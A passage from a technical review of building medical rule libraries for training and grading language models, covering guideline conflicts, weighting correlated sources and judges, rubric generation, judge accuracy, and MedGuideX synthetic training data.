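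When two versions of one guideline conflict, the obvious choice is to apply the newer rule. This often works between different guidelines on a fast-moving topic too. Older SGLT2 guidelines often exclude patients with a filtration rate below 30, while newer ones lower the limit to 20 or 25 or remove it for some uses. But the SGLT2 study also describes two 2023 guidelines that contradict each other on empagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor, for patients with a rate of 30 to 45, so publication year can't be used to choose between them. A recent guideline may also rely on older trials than the guideline it would override.

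Preferring the rule with stronger evidence tends to favour treatment over caution. Large trials often exclude the patients whom a drug is most likely to harm, so a warning may rest on a few case reports while the recommendation rests on trials of thousands of people. Following this principle could therefore lead to the woman taking a drug that makes her faint. Guideline bodies also grade evidence on different scales, so someone has to reconcile the scales before comparing the grades.

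Limiting each rule to its own jurisdiction resolves some conflicts. This is clearly right for laws and for referral rules that depend on a country's health service. It doesn't help if the user hasn't mentioned where they live, or if the conflicting rules come from the same country, as in the SGLT2 study. It can also hide a real disagreement about evidence, since a drug's safety doesn't depend on which country the patient is in.

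Asking an expert is the most reliable method for hard cases, but it is slow. For *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), 13 oncologists spent more than 130 hours matching 121 lung cancer patients to the correct path through a single American guideline. Settling the 2,442 local SGLT2 conflicts at one hour each would take a full-time expert over a year. Asking general questions, such as whether symptomatic low blood pressure overrides every reason for giving the drug, and applying each answer to all the pairs it covers would be much quicker.

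The panel should include experts from every specialty whose guidelines are involved, because an expert from one specialty might just repeat that specialty's side of the conflict. In the SGLT2 guidelines, diabetes specialists focus on ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, heart specialists on low blood pressure, and kidney specialists on changes in filtration and potassium.

The last option is to abstain, which means applying neither rule to patients covered by both while keeping both rules for everyone else. If developers do this for every conflict, the library will have no guidance for patients with several diseases, who are often most at risk from bad advice. A better approach is to add a criterion that rewards an answer for explaining the conflict and telling the patient to speak to a doctor before starting or stopping the drug.

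Abstaining also works better with a measure of confidence. Unell and colleagues trained a classifier to accept or reject a model's treatment recommendations, based partly on how consistently the model repeated its answer and whether other models agreed. Its AUROC was 0.804, so it would rank a randomly chosen correct recommendation above a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. They tested it within one guideline, not on conflicts between guidelines. A classifier this accurate could help choose which cases to send to an expert, but it makes too many mistakes to replace the expert.

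For a library of medical rules, a reasonable default is to separate rules by jurisdiction, let firm contraindications override recommendations, apply the more specific rule in the remaining conflicts, and send any still unresolved to experts. The people who settle a conflict should add the result to the rule record as an exception, with their names and reasons, so that others can challenge it.

### Weighting sources by accuracy

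When sources disagree about a fact, developers can combine their answers, giving more weight to the accurate sources. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) develops this idea for labelling training data. Experts write small programs called labelling functions, each of which votes for or against a label or abstains. A statistical model then estimates each function's accuracy and combines the votes.

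The simplest version assumes that the functions make their errors independently. If both answers are equally likely before anyone votes, the correct weight for a source with accuracy α is its log-odds:

weight = ln(α ÷ (1 − α))

Suppose three sources have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, which give them weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. If the first source votes yes and the other two vote no, the total is 2.20 against 1.70 and the answer is yes, although a majority vote would give no. The probability that yes is correct is only about 62%. A third opposing source with an accuracy of 0.7 would change the answer to no.

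The developer doesn't need to know the accuracies in advance, because the model can estimate them from how often the sources agree. In this example, the first source agrees with each of the others in 66% of cases, while the other two agree with each other in only 58%. If all three are better than chance, this means the first source is the most accurate.

Ratner and colleagues compared weighting the rules with a fixed order of precedence, in which the first rule that applies decides the label. Experts had often spent weeks or more tuning that order. On three tasks extracting facts from news and scientific papers, weighting raised the F1 score by about 2.3 points on average. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that puts data programming into practice. Experts using it built models 2.8 times as fast as by labelling data by hand, and the models' predictive performance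 was 45.5% better on average than after seven hours of hand labelling.

This evidence comes from questions with a right answer, such as whether a sentence reports that a gene causes a disease. Weighting should work equally well for deciding which efficiency a solar cell paper reports. It is much less suitable for the woman's case, where both rules may be correct for the patients they were written for, and accuracy scores can't be used to decide which rule should take priority.

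### When sources share their mistakes

The log-odds weights are wrong if sources copy one another. Suppose the source with an accuracy of 0.9 votes yes, and three guidelines with accuracies of 0.7 vote no. The three guidelines have a combined weight of 2.54, which beats the first source's 2.20. But if all three took their advice from the same trial, they should count as one source with a weight of 0.85, and the answer should be yes. Estimating accuracy from agreement makes this worse, because guidelines that copy one another agree almost perfectly and so appear very accurate.

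Ratner and colleagues let users declare such links, for example that two functions are near-duplicates or that one corrects another's mistakes. Declaring these links raised the F1 score by 2.3 points on a task of finding disease names in text. To find such links between guidelines, developers could compare the trials that each guideline cites.

Language models used as voters have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges made the same mistakes when choosing between two answers. They convert the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

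effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206 are equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. The more accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.56 they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still the most accurate of any group on that test, at 93.3%. A panel with a low effective number of judges can therefore still be accurate, but its unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

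A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between using frontier judges from one company and from several. A developer who wants to settle conflicts with a panel of models should therefore test the panel on conflicts that experts have already settled.

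### Conflicts in AI companies' behaviour rules

AI companies' constitutions also contain conflicts, as do model specifications, which describe in more detail how a model should behave. These conflicts are harder to find with a solver because terms such as "harm" and "objective" have no exact conditions for when they apply.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts by observing where models disagree. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models' answers diverged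 substantially in over 70,000 cases.

The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec, using three models from different companies as judges. A majority of judges found fault with all five answers in 0.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed least and 9.7% of those where the models disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. In one case, refusing a request went against the principle of assuming good intentions, while fulfilling it went against safety rules.

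The researchers designed the requests to cause conflicts, so these percentages don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. Five models from one company could also share a fault unrelated to the rules. The method is better at finding passages for a person to reread than at measuring how consistent a specification is.

The judges' disagreements also revealed unclear wording in the specification. Pairs of judges agreed on 68–77% of answers, and kappa across all three judges was 0.42. One answer gave a parent a home science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established science made it inaccurate. The specification could settle this by stating whether an omission counts as an error.

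*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a repeatable procedure for this kind of check. Models from several companies apply the written rules to real conversations, and their disagreements expose unclear passages. A person then describes the problem, a model drafts a revision and checks it against the rest of the document, and the person accepts or rejects it. This procedure would also suit a rule library, though it would miss passages that all the models misread in the same way.

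When a specification leaves a conflict unresolved, the people or models that label the training data resolve it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) sorts cases by whether the relevant principles all favour the same answer, conflict, or favour neither answer. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses that work, the last two kinds make up a large part of the data used for alignment training. In those cases, the annotator's preference becomes an unwritten rule.

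### What unresolved conflicts do to training

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a model trained on conflicting principles has to develop its own weighting of them, which ends up hidden in its parameters. Fine-tuning experiments support part of this claim.

In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, Chen (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems written in two incompatible but correct conventions. Day-first and month-first dates are an everyday example of such a conflict. Across 12 ways of arranging the data, the combined score under the two conventions stayed within 9.7%, but the share of correct answers in one convention ranged from 4% to 87%. With a typical training schedule, mixing or alternating the conventions gave a share of 41–49%, so the model chose between them almost as if at random. Presenting all of one convention and then all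 of the other gave 87%.

Adding a marker to the prompt showing which convention applied almost eliminated the effect of the order. This is a strong argument for including the jurisdiction, or whatever else decides which rule applies, in each training prompt built from a rule library. If English and American thresholds differ, a model trained on both without the country specified may give either one to any patient. A test that accepts only one threshold will also underestimate the model's ability.

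Chen's result applies to conventions that are equally correct. When one of two contradictory examples is wrong, developers should remove it. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models failed to learn roughly 15% of their training examples, and they identified contradictions in the data as one of five causes. Their method searches for similar prompts with contradictory answers and uses other language models to check which answer is right. It deletes wrong examples, but if both are right, it puts them in separate batches so that they never affect the same update. This raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.9 points and worked better than deleting every conflicting example.

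Separate batches don't teach the model when to use each answer, though. Chen also tried keeping the conventions separate this way, and it barely changed which one the model used. If two similar prompts have different correct answers, the prompts are probably missing the detail that distinguishes them, and adding that detail is better than rearranging the batches.

In reinforcement learning, the rewards from conflicting rules can cancel out. Suppose a rubric gives the woman's case five points for recommending the drug and five for withholding it. Every answer that makes a clear choice scores five, so GRPO does not train the model to prefer either choice. A lenient judge might award all ten points to an answer that recommends the drug in one paragraph and warns against it in the next, and training would then favour contradictory advice.

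## Matching rules to a prompt and judging an answer by them

A library of 5,000 rules may contain only five or ten that matter for a given prompt. To score an answer, a system has to find those few rules and apply them correctly, which takes six steps:

1. Read the case and list its facts, such as age, diagnoses and test results.
2. Retrieve candidate rules from the library.
3. Test whether each candidate's condition holds in this case.
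4. Extract what the rule concerns from the answer, such as a drug, a dose or a piece of advice.
5. Mark each criterion as met, not met or not applicable.
6. Record the reason, with the passages and values behind it.

The first three steps depend only on the prompt, so the system can do them once per prompt and reuse the result for every answer the model writes during training. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake in these steps affects every answer to that prompt.

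### Finding the rules that apply

Most retrieval software finds passages whose text resembles the prompt, but resemblance is a poor guide to whether a rule applies. A question about a father with weight loss and back pain may resemble a rule about physiotherapy for back pain more than it resembles the pancreatic cancer rule.

In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) test the conditions directly. A model splits a document into rules, each with one condition and one action. It then checks each rule separately, answering yes or no to whether the input satisfies the condition. The model that writes the output sees only the actions of the matching rules.

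The test used 107 Wikipedia sentences that editors had flagged as biased. DeepSeek-V4 fixed 68.2% of them with the matching rules, 60.8% with rules from the best similarity search, and 63.5% with all 131 rules in the prompt. The matching rules beat the full set by only about five sentences, which is weak evidence that selection improves the output. Selection did reduce the average number of rules in the prompt from 131 to 21.

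The method did less well when several rules interacted. On 156 questions about whether a basketball league's labour agreement allows teams' transactions, it got 44.2% right, compared with 42.9% for the same model without rules. The matching rules raised accuracy from 54.1% to 65.6% on questions about a single transaction, so they must have lowered accuracy on the more complex questions.

Testing 5,000 conditions for every prompt would also take a lot of compute. A program can first use the fields in each rule's record to discard rules for the wrong country, drug or age group, as long as it keeps any rule that the prompt doesn't give enough information to exclude.

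Developers should measure missed rules and misapplied rules separately. *RuleWeaver* (2026), a benchmark that mixes relevant rules with distractors, reports the share of relevant rules that a model cites and the share of cited rules that it applies correctly. For a rule library, missed rules are more worrying than misapplied ones because a missed rule, such as a contraindication, leaves no wrong verdict in the record for someone to find.

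### When the prompt leaves something out

A prompt may also omit a fact needed to check a rule's condition, as in the earlier example about kidney function. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) has a model label each finding in a medical note as present, absent or unknown and copy the words that support the label. A program rejects any label whose quotation isn't in the note, then works out which results are still possible.

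For example, in the HEART score for chest pain, 0–3 points means low risk, 4–6 moderate and 7 or more high. Suppose the documented findings add up to 2 points, but the note omits troponin, a blood test worth 0 to 2 points. The total could be from 2 to 4, which spans low and moderate risk, so the program requests the test. If the documented findings add up to 0, the risk is low whatever the test shows, so the program doesn't request it.

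On 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, this method chose the right category 99.4% of the time and asked an average of 0.92 questions per case. Asking about every missing finding was equally accurate but took 1.78 questions per case. Treating missing findings as normal lowered accuracy to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. Vera Zúñiga had designed half the cases so that the note alone couldn't determine the category, but real notes may be no more complete. Of 584 published case reports, only 52% contained enough information to determine the category, and for HEART the figure was 13%.

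A rule library can use the same calculation to check whether a missing fact could change which rule applies. A rubric should reward an answer for asking about the fact only if it could.

### Leaving the decision to code

Once the facts are known, either a model or a program can work out what the guideline recommends. Lu and colleagues compared the two on lung cancer. They gave both the same structured patient facts and reference cancer stage, and had each choose which of nine treatment scenarios fitted the patient. The table shows how often each chose the exact scenario, and how often it chose at least the right broader group.

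| Who chose the scenario | Exact scenario | Right group |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% |
| Model that also had the guideline's entry rules | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| The same, with nine worked examples added | 35.4% | 93.3% |
| Program | 79.9% | 94.2% |

With step-by-step reasoning, the model found the right group of scenarios as often as the program did, but it frequently confused scenarios within a group. The gap was widest for patients whose cancer had spread, where the program chose the exact scenario in 86.8% of cases and the best model set-up did so in 52.1%. For other patients, the figures were 73.5% for the program and 69.4% for the model. The reference scenarios come from the treating doctors' plans, so a program that followed the guideline perfectly could still score below 100%.

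The program's advantage also depended on the benchmark. On a benchmark of conclusions drawn from guideline decision trees, the system with the program scored 96.3%, against 83.7% for the best method that had the model make the decision. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the scores were 69.7% and 69.4%, partly because the rules can leave several options open. Even there, the program reduced the number of model calls. The system needed two per case, while the runner-up, a method based on discussion among several models, needed about 21.

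These results come from models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Vera Zúñiga's study, Claude Opus 5.5 did the whole task itself and got 99.6% of cases right, so a frontier model might close much of the gap. Code would still be more consistent and easier to inspect.

However, the code's results depend on its inputs. When Lu and colleagues left the program unchanged but replaced the structured facts with a free-text summary and a model's guess at the cancer stage, its exact matches fell from 67.0% to 24.7%. Their model therefore fills in a fixed list of values. The code then chooses the path, and the model writes an answer within the options the code allows. A grading system can divide the work the same way, except that in the last step a judge compares an existing answer with those options.

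### How one wrong value reverses a verdict

*From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations, lists typical extraction errors, such as reading a heart rate of 76 as 176, confusing units, or taking a laboratory value from an earlier visit. The last can be especially hard to detect because the value is real.

For example, a woman writes that her mother has type 2 diabetes, high blood sugar, and a filtration rate that fell from 52 last year to 27 last week. She asks whether her mother should restart metformin. In this simplified library, one rule requires an answer to advise against metformin if the rate is below 30. Another requires it to support metformin if the rate is 45 or above and blood sugar is high. The table shows what happens if the model extracts last year's value.

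| Step | Extracted value: 27 | Extracted value: 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against metformin (below 30) | Applies | Not applicable |
| Rule for metformin (45 or above) | Not applicable | Applies |
| Answer that advises against metformin | Met | Not met |
| Answer that advises restarting it | Not met | Met |

The harmful answer passes and the safe one fails, even though both rules, the code's comparison of the numbers, and the judge's interpretation of both answers are correct. The mistake is in reading the prompt, so it affects every answer in the group, and training would steadily push the model towards recommending metformin.

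The usual checks wouldn't catch this error. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a system with 55 clinical calculators that extracts a value again if its unit or size looks wrong. That might catch a rate of 520, but 52 is plausible. Checking the quotation wouldn't help either, since 52 does appear in the message. A better safeguard is to extract every filtration rate with its date and have the program choose the latest. The system should also store the value and date with the verdict, so that a reviewer who notices a bad verdict can trace its source.

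### Selecting criteria or writing new ones

No library covers every prompt. The alternative to selecting stored rules is to write new criteria for each prompt, using retrieved material as a guide.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) retrieves rubrics that physicians have already written. For each HealthBench question, it finds the 20 most similar questions and gives their rubrics to Qwen3-14B as examples for writing a new one. A judge scored the same answers with the generated rubrics and with the physicians' own. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.545, compared with 0.466 with random examples and 0.426 with none. Retrieval reduced the share of physicians' criteria that the generated rubrics missed from 56% to 41%, but it also produced more redundant criteria.

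One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' rubric penalised answers that recommended manoeuvres she couldn't perform on herself. The retrieval-based rubric covered the urgent transfer and the rural setting but had no criterion about such manoeuvres. It also gave −10 points for "Avoids recommending unsafe or unproven interventions", which would take points away from safe answers if read literally. All five negative criteria in the rubric written without examples had the same fault. If the fault is common, it may help explain why rubrics written without examples gave an average score of −0.035, while the physicians' rubrics gave 0.366. A program that looked for words such as "avoids" in criteria with negative points would catch most of these mistakes.

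Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, retrieve medical sources instead of rubrics. Their system works in three stages, all using the model Llama-3.3-70B:

1. It writes three to five search queries, searches a restricted set of medical websites, and combines the best five results into one summary.
2. It splits the summary into separate facts. In parallel, it lists what the user needs from the answer, including any important information missing from the question.
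3. It drafts a rubric from both lists, then adds missing points and removes unsupported ones.

On 254 HealthBench conversations, the new system's rubrics covered 50.2% of the physicians' requirements. GPT-4o, writing rubrics in one step without retrieval, covered 40.8%. Llama-3.3-70B covered only 6.3% in one step, hardly more than a generic rubric did, so the one-step prompt may have suited it badly. Only 29% of the new system's requirements matched anything in the physicians' rubrics. Nobody has approved the rest, though they may still be valid, since physicians leave things out too.

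Chen and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics could expose a single serious flaw, such as a missing warning, in an otherwise unchanged answer. With their rubrics, the judge scored the original above the flawed version in 38% of pairs and tied the rest, so most of these flaws would not have changed a reward. The judge scored the original higher in 30% of pairs with GPT-4o's rubrics and in 19% with no rubric.

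The list of what the user needs was the most important component. Removing it lowered coverage by 14.6 points, while removing the step that splits the evidence into facts lowered it by only 0.4. This suggests that a library made entirely of clinical facts would miss much of what physicians look for. Writing a rubric takes six model calls and about 43 seconds, which is practical if the system writes one rubric per prompt and reuses it for every answer.

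### A fixed store with small additions

A system can also combine the two designs. In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe AdaptRubric, which judges whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer or phone. It has a fixed bank of eight rubrics, one for each family of tasks (such as deleting something, sending a message or finding information), with a general rubric as a fallback. The system identifies the task's family, retrieves its rubric and adds zero to two checks specific to the task. Each added check must be based on explicit wording in the user's instruction.

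In one example, the user wanted text added to the top of a note, but the agent put it below the existing text. Other judging methods passed the result because the text was there. AdaptRubric's stored rubric covered the edit in general, and an added check covered the position.

On 1,409 recorded attempts, AdaptRubric had an average F1 score of 86.6%, compared with 84.9% and 81.1% for the two main alternatives. In an ablation with one model, removing either the stored rubric or the additions lowered performance by 2.0 points, and removing both lowered it by 5.9. Training an agent with rewards from AdaptRubric raised its success rate from 19.7% to 23.9%, but the best alternative reached 23.1%, which is too close to show a clear difference. The researchers built the bank partly from attempts at tasks in the benchmark they used for training, so AdaptRubric might work less well on unfamiliar apps.

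The same arrangement would suit a medical library. Stored rules have sources and experts have reviewed them, so they should make up most of the rubric. The system can add a few criteria for details in the prompt, label them as unreviewed and give them less weight. If the system keeps adding the same criterion, an expert should consider making it a permanent rule.

### Errors on single criteria

Even with the right criterion and the right facts, judges make mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested inexpensive models from autumn 2026 on HealthBench's consensus criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the physicians' majority on 70% of verdicts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 80%.

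These models shared many of their errors, as did the judges that Hossain and colleagues tested. Across nine sets of human judgments, when Jev, the option-picking model, was confidently wrong, 96% of the other models' verdicts matched its answer. About 50% would have matched if the models' errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may instead be mistakes in the human labels.

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 judged answers much more accurately when given one criterion at a time than when given a whole checklist. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met") was 82% with single criteria and 70% with the checklist when it reasoned before deciding, and 75% and 63% when it did not. On a harder set of cases, GPT-4o scored only 56%, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored 85%, but this is probably too high, since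 o3 was one of the two models that had settled the correct labels for that set.

The judges were weak on vague criteria, such as general quality or staying in a role, and on checking format, which a program can often do. In an example from *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a response had to contain the letter "p" at least 15 times. One response had 16 and the other 13. A judge that counted with a program chose correctly in all six runs, while one that only read the responses chose wrongly every time. In the single-turn tasks of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, a criterion fails if its automatic check fails, whatever the judge decided. When a criterion doesn't apply, the benchmark leaves it out of the score.

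Small models are attractive as judges because training requires many verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of getting a verdict from them. The model can write its verdict, a program can compare the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No", or a probe, which is a simple classifier, can be trained to predict the verdict from the model's internal activations. The table shows macro-F1 on science questions.

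| Judge | Written verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The small model's activations evidently contain much more information than its written verdicts about whether an answer meets a criterion. The probe also needs few examples, reaching 0.805 after training on answers to just 100 questions. However, the labels came from GPT-4o, so a probe learns GPT-4o's mistakes too. The researchers checked 600 labels from a related dataset and agreed with about 91%. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity.

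Probes also lose accuracy outside their training data. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe fell to 0.741 on answers written by other models. A probe trained on science criteria scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine. A developer who adds a specialty to a library should therefore collect labels from that specialty and retest the probe.

When Xie and colleagues used the probes as rewards, the most accurate probe didn't produce the best model. Training with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe raised a model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, while the more accurate 8-billion-parameter probe raised it only to 0.506. The larger probes more often gave answers scores near the extremes, which left GRPO with smaller differences between answers to learn from.

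## Generating training examples from rules

Developers can also run an executable rule on invented patients to produce questions with known answers, then train a model on them. This takes little effort because a program works out every answer. But errors in the rule can produce wrong answers, and the model may learn superficial patterns in the examples instead of the rule.

### Running a rule on invented patients

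The process has four steps:

1. Choose a value for each of the rule's inputs, such as age 67, weight loss, back pain and CT available.
2. Run the rule and store its output as the correct answer.
3. Turn the inputs into a question.
4. Give a language model the code, the inputs and the output, and have it write out the reasoning that connects them.

For the pancreatic cancer rule, the reasoning might be: "He is 67, which is at least 60. He has lost weight and has back pain, which is a listed sign. CT is available, so the doctor should consider an urgent CT scan."

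Choosing inputs at random works badly. The pancreatic rule has five paths from its first condition to an output. Suppose a developer invents 10,000 adults, of whom 30% are 60 or over, 5% have lost weight, 40% have a listed sign and 90% can get a CT scan, with each fact independent of the others.

| Path | Output | Random sample | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | Rule doesn't apply | 7,000 | 100 |
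| 60 or over, no weight loss | Rule doesn't apply | 2,850 | 100 |
| 60 or over, weight loss, no listed sign | Rule doesn't apply | 90 | 100 |
| All conditions met, CT available | Consider urgent CT | 54 | 300 |
| All conditions met, no CT | Consider urgent ultrasound | 6 | 300 |

A model that always answered "the rule doesn't apply" would be right 99.4% of the time on the random sample. The balanced set has 300 examples of each output, so always giving the same answer would no longer score well. It also includes every path, so each condition changes the output in some of the examples.

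Covering every path is not enough to teach the exact threshold. If the younger patients are all about 30 and the older ones about 80, a model could learn that the rule concerns "old people", so the developer should include many patients aged 58 to 61. Balancing also makes scan recommendations much more common, with two-thirds of the new examples recommending a scan, compared with 0.6% of the random sample. A model trained on them may recommend scans too readily, so it needs testing on a realistic mix of patients as well.

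### Changing one fact

In a counterfactual example, the model must work out how a rule's output would change if one fact were different. The simplest kind is made by changing one fact, such as the father's age from 67 to 58, and running the rule again. A harder kind also hides a fact. For example, the model is told that a 67-year-old man has back pain, that CT is available, and that the rule's output is "consider urgent CT", but it isn't told his weight. It must then work out what the output would be if CT were unavailable.

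*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of problem into three steps. First, abduction infers the hidden fact that he must have lost weight, because otherwise the rule wouldn't have applied. Then intervention changes only the availability of CT. Finally, prediction applies the rule to the new facts and gives "consider urgent ultrasound".

Sometimes the known facts don't determine the hidden one. If the man is 58, the rule doesn't apply whether or not he has lost weight, so there are two defensible answers to what it would recommend if he were 67. Vashishtha and colleagues create such cases on purpose and score a model against all the valid answers. *MedGuideX* uses the same three steps for medical questions, but its counterfactual reward requires the model to name the hidden value that the generator happened to choose. A model that reasoned correctly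 to another possible value would get no credit.

### From guidelines to training data in MedGuideX

MedGuideX started from an open collection of 37,970 guideline documents. The researchers kept only US sources, because recommendations differ between countries, and used a language model to discard incomplete documents and record each guideline's subject and target population. When documents matched on both, they kept only the newest. This removes old editions, but it could also remove a guideline on testing for a disease because a newer one covers its treatment. The final set had 841 documents, 607 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and 234 from PubMed.

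They split these into 3,127 chunks of up to about 4,500 words, with at most four chunks per document and two recommendations per chunk, so even a long guideline could contribute at most eight recommendations. Documents averaged 3.7 chunks, so most must have reached the four-chunk limit.

The language model proposed 4,750 recommendations. The researchers dropped 827 that had no clear condition and action and 127 near-duplicates. They turned the remaining 3,796 into decision trees. Of these trees, 2,800 passed a check by a language model, and 2,793 of those became working Python functions.

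Running the functions produced 4,963 factual questions. For the counterfactual set, the researchers changed one input in each of 7,993 cases, discarded the 788 in which the output stayed the same, and balanced the rest, which left 5,028. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the reasoning for the counterfactual questions.

The researchers aimed to cover every condition in each tree, but the final factual set is too small to do so. Even a rule with one yes-or-no condition needs two examples, so 2,793 functions need at least 5,586 examples. The counterfactual questions fill some of the gaps.

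A more serious weakness is that only a language model checked the trees against the guidelines. If 10% of the functions were wrong, about 280 would produce wrong answers, and training would reward the model for repeating those answers.

### Training and results

The researchers trained two general models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, in two stages. They first fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of factual and counterfactual questions with written reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning with GRPO on the factual questions, with 24 attempts at each. An attempt scored 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the required format. For the larger model, the two stages took about 49 hours in total on eight RTX 5090 graphics cards, which is little compute by the standards of model training.

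They tested the models on four benchmarks: US medical exam questions (MedQA), published case reports (MedCaseReasoning), hospital records of four abdominal conditions, and emergency department diagnoses. The table compares the final 9-billion-parameter model with other ways of using guidelines.

| What the researchers did with Qwen3.5-9B | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Had it write a decision tree for each case from retrieved recommendations, which a program then ran | 40.20 |
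| Fine-tuned it on raw guideline text | 48.45 |
| Left it unchanged | 53.29 |
| Put three worked examples in the prompt | 54.08 |
| Put retrieved guideline passages in the prompt | 54.12 |
| Trained it on generated questions, with a judge's score for following the guideline added to the reward | 56.15 |
| Trained it on generated questions without the judge's score (MedGuideX) | 58.77 |

The trained model scored 5.5 points higher than the unchanged model. Across the four benchmarks, training corrected 325 wrong answers and made 93 correct answers wrong. Fine-tuning on raw text made the model worse, which is good evidence that turning guidelines into questions matters.

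The other comparisons are weaker. The retrieval system found passages by matching words and cut each one to 700 characters (roughly a hundred words), which is often too short to hold a recommendation and its exceptions. A stronger retrieval system might have done much better.

The gap between 56.15 and 58.77 shows that adding this judge's score to the reward did harm. Both models started from the same fine-tuned version and earned rewards for matching the functions' answers, so the judge's score was the only difference in the reward. This finding is useful, but it is narrower than the conclusion the researchers draw from the gap, which is that executable rules supervise a model more precisely than a judge does.

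To choose the training mix, the researchers compared several versions on MedCaseReasoning and MedQA. An equal mix of factual and counterfactual questions did best with fine-tuning alone, while factual questions did best with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers suggest that factual questions did better in reinforcement learning because they are closer to the benchmark questions. The strict counterfactual reward may also have contributed, since it could mark valid reasoning as wrong. Combining fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gave the largest gains, 8.7 points on MedCaseReasoning and 6.9 on MedQA.

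They also used these two benchmarks to choose which saved version of the model to keep. The gains on the other two were only 3.6 and 3.0 points, which are probably better estimates of the gains to expect elsewhere.

None of the four benchmarks tests whether the model follows the 2,793 rules. They mostly test diagnosis, while much of the CDC's guidance concerns infections and prevention. So some of the improvement may come from practice at working through a patient's facts in order, rather than from the content of the rules. Testing the model on new patients to whom the same rules apply would have helped separate these two effects.

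### The physicians' comparison

Two physicians compared the model's written reasoning with GPT-5.0's on 30 cases from MedCaseReasoning. The researchers chose cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, hid the models' names and randomised the order of the answers. Each physician judged 20 cases, with ten in common, which gave 40 judgments on each quality.

| Quality | Preferred MedGuideX | Preferred GPT-5.0 | Same |
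|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the evidence | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Complete reasoning | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clear reasoning | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The researchers report that MedGuideX won 76.86% of the comparisons overall, excluding ties. Including ties, it won 93 of 160 judgments, or 58%. Its clearest advantage was in completeness, which may partly reflect the length of its answers. In the only full case that shows both models' answers, on an eye disease, GPT-5.0 gave a few sentences of reasoning and MedGuideX gave a long paragraph. Physicians asked which answer covers more of the evidence will tend to choose the longer one.

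The study is therefore decent evidence that a small model can learn to explain a correct diagnosis thoroughly, but not that the small model is better at diagnosis. GPT-5.0, which is well behind today's best models, averaged 65.30% on the four benchmarks.

### Training on intensive-care scores

Some medical definitions are exact enough that a program can apply them without a language model extracting anything. *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler, 2025) uses three from intensive care. SOFA scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the scores. SAPS-II combines measurements such as heart rate and age into a probability of dying in hospital. Sepsis-3 defines sepsis as a suspected infection with a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score.

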